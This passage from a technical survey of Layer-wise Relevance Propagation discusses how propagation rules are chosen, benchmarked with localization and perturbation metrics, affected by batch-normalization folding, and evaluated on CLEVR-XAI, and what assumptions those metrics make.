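Normalization is harder to handle because the scores depend on $\varepsilon$, a constant included only to prevent division by zero. For the RMSNorm layer with inputs 3 and 4, a baseline of zero and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the scores for the first output are 5.1 and −4.3, which add up to the output of 0.85. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ they become 4.5 and −3.6, although the output is the same to five decimal places. This happens because almost all of the output's change occurs very close to the baseline, where $\varepsilon$ controls the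 slope. A nonzero baseline would avoid this, but someone would have to choose one for every layer, and the scores would depend on that choice.

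## Choosing rules by measured performance

No theory yet determines which propagation rule a network needs. Practitioners therefore choose rules by experience, by how the heatmaps look and, increasingly, by benchmark scores.

### A rule for each part of the network

The 2019 overview of LRP by Montavon, Binder and others recommends LRP-0 for the upper layers of an image classifier such as VGG-16, LRP-ε for the middle layers and the γ-rule for the lower ones. Its argument for LRP-0 is that the upper layers entangle the concepts behind different classes, since about 4,000 neurons have to serve 1,000 classes, and that a rule close to the gradient handles this best. The middle layers represent concepts more separately, but stacking many layers and reusing filters across the image introduces spurious variation, which LRP-ε filters out. In the lower layers, the γ-rule spreads relevance over a whole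 feature instead of singling out pixels, which makes the map easier to read.

The reason for the γ-rule has more to do with the people reading the explanation than with the network. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* likewise recommends smoother rules for the lower layers because those layers are close to the map that people see. For a similar reason, the overview advises asking users which explanation they understand best, but an explanation that is easy to understand can still be wrong.

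The other two reasons concern the network, but Sixt and Landgraf call them vague. Without a measure of entanglement or spurious variation, nobody can calculate where the upper layers end or how large ε should be.

The earlier network $f=\max(0,x+y)-\max(0,x)$ makes the entanglement argument more exact. Its first hidden neuron mixes $x$ and $y$, and the output then subtracts $x$ again. At $x=y=1$, LRP-0 in the top layer gives the hidden neurons relevance of 2 and −1. The z⁺-rule in the layer below then correctly assigns 0 to $x$ and 1 to $y$. With the z⁺-rule in both layers, $x$ wrongly scores 0.5, so the signed rule is needed where the network subtracts.

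Adding a neuron that computes $\max(0,h_1-h_2)$, and having the output copy it, moves the subtraction one layer lower. The function stays the same because $x$ and $y$ are never negative in this network. LRP-0 in the top layer and the z⁺-rule in the two layers below again give $x$ a score of 0.5. A layer's position is only a rough guide to where the important subtractions happen.

Other recommendations differ in detail. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses LRP-ε near the output, the γ-rule in intermediate layers and the bounded-input rule near the input. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that such mixtures work well for images, while LRP-ε with a small ε works well in convolutional networks for text. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues suggest raising α from 1 to 2 if the heatmaps are too diffuse, and trying further rules if they are still unsatisfactory.

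### Measuring composites

By 2019, many users explained image classifiers with the composite described earlier, which applies LRP-0 or LRP-ε to the dense layers and the αβ-rule to the convolutional layers. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, write that this practice had "tacitly emerged" from human observation alone, and they were the first to measure its effect. Some versions of the composite add the flat rule at the input, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs.

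The flat rule conserves relevance but does not depend on what the neuron computed. Users control the map's level of detail by choosing how many layers to apply the rule to. Applying it to more layers makes the map coarser, and applying it to all the convolutional layers produces a map that shows only roughly where the object is.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box around the object:

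$$\mu=\frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}},\qquad \mu_w=\mu\cdot\frac{\text{image area}}{\text{box area}}.$$

The weighted version, $\mu_w$, gives more credit for finding small objects, and a map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* reports tests of CaffeNet on about 10,000 PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, many of which show objects of several classes, and of VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each labelled with one class. The table shows the paper's averages.

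| Method | VOC, $\mu_w$ | VOC, $\mu$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at input | 2.72 | 0.532 | 1.90 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.66 | 0.539 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat rule at input | 2.60 | 0.535 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.48 | 0.504 | 1.80 | 0.693 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 0.480 | 1.35 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 0.470 | 1.64 | 0.710 |
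| αβ-rule throughout, α = 2 | 1.84 | 0.452 | 1.70 | 0.706 |
| z⁺-rule throughout | 1.49 | 0.403 | 1.61 | 0.699 |
| Even spread | 1.00 | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 |

On the VOC photographs, every composite did better than every rule used alone, which is good evidence that composites locate objects better when a picture contains several classes. The advantage is less consistent on ImageNet. By the unweighted measure, guided backpropagation and both αβ-rules did better than three of the four composites. Guided backpropagation came within 0.004 of the best composite even though its maps hardly depend on the class, which is not surprising because these photographs have only one labelled class.

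The best settings also vary. On VOC, adding the flat rule raised $\mu_w$ for the composite with α = 2 but lowered it for the one with α = 1. LRP-0 did better than the αβ-rules on VOC but worse on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's greater depth, which makes its gradients noisier. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed both the network and the dataset.

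### Folding batch normalization into other layers

Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which shift and rescale activations to make training more stable. After training, the shift and scale are fixed, so the layer computes $s(z-m)+t$ with constants $s$, $m$ and $t$. If it follows a linear layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$, one can replace both with a single linear layer:

$$w_{\text{new}}=s\,w,\qquad b_{\text{new}}=s\,(b-m)+t.$$

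*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) studies canonization, which means rewriting a network without changing its output. This rewriting can still change the LRP scores.

If the neuron with contributions of 3 and −2 is followed by a normalization with $s=-1$, $m=0$ and $t=2$, the output is $-1+2=1$. When a program passes relevance through the normalization unchanged, the z⁺-rule gives the inputs scores of 1 and 0. Folding changes the contributions to −3 and 2, and the scores to 0 and 1 (leaving the bias out of the denominator). The folded scores reflect the correct direction, since raising the second input raises the output. LRP-0 gives −3 and 2 with or without folding if the program treats the normalization as a linear layer and includes the biases in the denominators.

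Folding is simple in VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, where the normalization comes directly after a convolution. If the normalization comes before a convolution that pads the image border with zeros, the shift does not apply to the padding, so the new bias has to vary across the image. DenseNet has a ReLU between the normalization and the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalization and the ReLU, using a modified ReLU whose threshold depends on the normalization, and then fold the normalization into the convolution.

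They tested the effect on photographs from 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The table shows some results before and after folding. The "z⁺ composite" uses LRP-ε in the dense layers and the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers. The last column compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen other class, and lower values are better.

| Network and method | Perturbation test | Relevance on object | Similarity between classes |
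|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, z⁺ composite | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-18, z⁺ composite | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| DenseNet-121, z⁺ composite | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.39 → 0.48 |
| DenseNet-121, z⁺-rule throughout | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.89 |
| EfficientNet-B0, z⁺ composite | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| EfficientNet-B0, composite with α = 2 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.51 |

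Folding usually helped, most of all on DenseNet, but EfficientNet was the notable exception. Of the three methods tested on that network, the composite with α = 2 had the best perturbation score before folding and the worst after. Pahde and colleagues conclude that α = 2 suits EfficientNet poorly. Testing only the original network would have led to the opposite conclusion, even though both versions compute the same function.

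On DenseNet, the maps for different classes became more alike after folding. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the maps concentrating more on the object, and they advise caution with this measure. Their explanation fits the localization scores, but a loss of information about the class would also make the maps more alike, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

### Searching for the best setting

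Pahde and colleagues also searched for good values of γ in VGG-13, which is slightly shallower than VGG-16. They divided the layers into four groups: low, middle and high convolutional layers, and dense layers. They tried six values from 0 to 10 in each group, and the combinations, with and without folding, came to 2,592 configurations.

The best configuration differed from metric to metric. A high γ in the lowest layers scored well on perturbation, localization and simplicity, which supports the usual advice about those layers. The lowest layers also largely determined how stable the maps were under small changes to the image. γ in the dense layers mostly determined how much the maps changed with the class, which agrees with the matrix argument.

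Methods can rank differently even on metrics for the same property. Pahde and colleagues measured localization by the share of relevance that falls on the object and by the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that lie on it, where k is the number of pixels in the object. On VGG-16 after folding, the composite with α = 2 was the best of three methods on the first measure (0.77) and the worst on the second (0.67). This can happen when a map puts much of its relevance on a few pixels of the object and ranks the remaining pixels badly.

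Two measures of faithfulness also ranked the methods differently on PASCAL VOC 2012. One was the usual perturbation test, and the other removed random sets of pixels and correlated the change in output with the sum of the removed pixels' scores. On VGG-16 after folding, the composite with α = 2 was the best of the three methods in the perturbation test and the worst by correlation. But the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.05, so their ranking means little. Pahde and colleagues had already enlarged the perturbations because the correlations were otherwise close to zero.

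*EVO-LRP* (2025) replaces the grid with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the settings and keeps the better ones. It optimises separately for faithfulness, sensitivity and sparseness, producing a map for each. It then subtracts a map for all classes from each of these, adds up the differences, and clips the highest and lowest 1% of the scores. The combined map looks sharper than those of the standard methods it is compared with, but its scores no longer add up to the output. It is also not guaranteed to do well on any of the three metrics, because each was optimised separately.

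The game variant selected for localization, described earlier, shows the same conflict between metrics. When a search covers many settings, the best setting's lead may also be partly due to chance, so a fair comparison requires images not used in the search.

### What the metrics assume

Sixt and Landgraf call evaluating explanations inherently circular, because judging an explanation requires the understanding of the model that the explanation is supposed to provide. A metric avoids this circularity only by relying on an assumption about the model. Tuning a propagation rule to the metric then builds that assumption into the rule's explanations.

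Localization tests assume that the model relies on the same parts of an image as people would. Kohlbrenner and colleagues acknowledged this assumption and tested it by covering either the object or the background with the dataset's average colour. Covering the object lowered the correct class's score more than covering the background did, especially for small objects.

The check supports the assumption on average but not for every image. For example, when a model relies on the source tags in the PASCAL VOC 2007 horse pictures, a correct heatmap lies mostly outside the box and so gets a low score. Someone who selects rules by localization could therefore reject the ones that best reveal spurious cues, even though finding such cues is one of the main uses of LRP.

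Datasets can also make the test too easy. Most ImageNet objects are near the centre of the picture, so even a method that ignored the model and always highlighted the centre would score fairly well. For this reason, Pahde and colleagues added PASCAL VOC, whose pictures are more varied.

Perturbation tests do not assume that the model relies on the object, but they use its output on altered images that may be unlike any in the training data. Suppose two pixels are equal in every training image. The models $f=x_1$ and $g=4x_2-3x_1$ then agree on all of these images. At $(1,1)$ both are 1, but setting the first pixel to zero lowers $f$ to 0 and raises $g$ to 4. Both results are correct for the altered image, but they show a difference between the models that does not occur on real images.

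Pahde and colleagues blur regions of the image, which looks more natural than covering them with grey patches but leaves some of the information in place. A low perturbation score can therefore mean that the map was wrong, that the blurred region still contained enough evidence, or that the network responded unpredictably to the alteration.

### The CLEVR-XAI case

With synthetic images, researchers can know in advance where relevance should fall. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes of simple objects that differ in shape, size, colour and material. About 40,000 simple questions ask for a property of one object, and 100,000 complex ones require comparing or relating several objects. Masks mark the objects needed to answer each question, so researchers can check whether relevance falls on them.

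Arras and colleagues trained a relation network, a model that answers questions about images, and found that the z⁺-rule located the target objects very well. This seemed to contradict the finding that the rule's heatmaps lose their connection to the class. They suggested that this loss might matter mainly in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a relation network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, close to the original's 93.3%. They compared 1,000 z⁺ maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and with maps for the correct answer to a different question about the same scene.

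In the examples, changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, while changing the answer made no visible difference to the maps. With each map scaled from 0 to 1, about ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range when the question changed as when the answer did. Most pixels changed little in either case, because much of each scene is empty background.

The architecture explains how a map can depend on the question but not on the answer. The convolutional layers reduce the image to a grid of 8 by 8 positions, each with 24 numbers. The network then forms all 4,096 pairs of positions and attaches to each pair its coordinates and the same 128-number encoding of the question. A small dense network processes each pair, and another dense network turns the sum of the results into an answer.

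The question therefore affects the activations below the final dense layers. Training aligns the image features with the question encoding, so pairs that contain the object in question tend to produce larger activations. Suppose the question is about the red object, and one of the summed numbers receives 9 from pairs with that object and 1 from all the others. The z⁺-rule then assigns 90% of that number's relevance to the pairs with the red object, whichever answer is being explained, because it divides relevance in proportion to the contributions from the forward pass.

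The benchmark cannot detect that the choice of answer has no effect on the z⁺ maps, because its mask depends only on the question and the scene. If the question is about the shape of the red object, the mask is the same for "cube" and "sphere". Even if the maps for both answers should highlight the same object, the features that support "cube" should count against "sphere", and the z⁺ maps show no such difference. They can show a user which object the network used, but not why it gave one answer rather than the other.

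Sixt and Landgraf point out that, as a result, if someone retrained the final layers so that the model answered "sphere" where it used to answer "cube", the explanation would not reflect the change.

The results of Pahde and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop LRP, show the same pattern. They used the bounded-input rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule in all the others. After folding, 83% of the relevance fell on the target objects for simple questions and 86% for complex ones. The maps for the correct answer and for another answer chosen at random had a similarity of 1.00 for simple questions and 0.99 for complex ones.

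The localization scores also depend on how one combines the three colour channels. Pahde and colleagues followed the benchmark's practice of squaring each channel's positive relevance before summing over the channels. If one channel gives an object pixel a relevance of 3 and a background pixel a relevance of 1, the object's share is 75% before squaring and 90% afterwards. Squaring makes the map look more precise even though the propagation rule has not changed.

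### When a rule can be useful before it is understood

The best argument for choosing rules by experiment is that many tools work before anyone can explain why. When LRP highlighted the source tag on the horse pictures, cutting out the tag confirmed the discovery without any theory of the rule. To be useful for finding faults this way, a rule only has to lead to good hypotheses more often than methods that take less effort. A wrong hypothesis wastes some time but does no lasting harm if someone tests it.

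*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still describes LRP as a way to reveal such cues. It also describes Conditional Relevance Propagation, a variant that sends relevance only through chosen channels. In a classifier of smiling faces, for example, a user can examine channels that respond to mouths separately from those that respond to watermarks. The variant also lets users search the model systematically for concepts that affect its decisions.

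The argument is weaker when nobody tests the suggestion, for example when a patient receives a heatmap as the reason for a diagnosis. It also gives little support for concluding that a model doesn't rely on spurious cues just because its heatmaps show none.

Good benchmark results on VGG-16 are only weak evidence that a rule will work on a new model, as the reversal on EfficientNet shows. A more convincing test would be to train a copy of the new model on images in which a small watermark often accompanies one class, but also appears on some other images and is missing from some images of that class. Adding and removing the watermark would show whether the model relies on it, and the training data would have included both kinds of image. One could then measure how often the rule highlights the watermark when the model uses it and when it does not. This avoids assuming that the model relies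 on the object, although a planted watermark may be easier to find than a natural cue.

The test should also cover explanations for more than one class. It should include some images where the evidence for two classes lies in different places and others where it lies on the same object, since a composite can pass on the first kind and fail on the second. Guided backpropagation, an edge detector and a map that always highlights the centre are useful baselines, because the test gives no evidence that a rule captures how the model decides if the rule does no better than these.

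Researchers would need to choose the metric and settings on one set of images and report results on another. If they plan to use the scores to decide which neurons to edit, they should test the scores by editing neurons, because success at locating objects is little evidence that the scores will work for editing.
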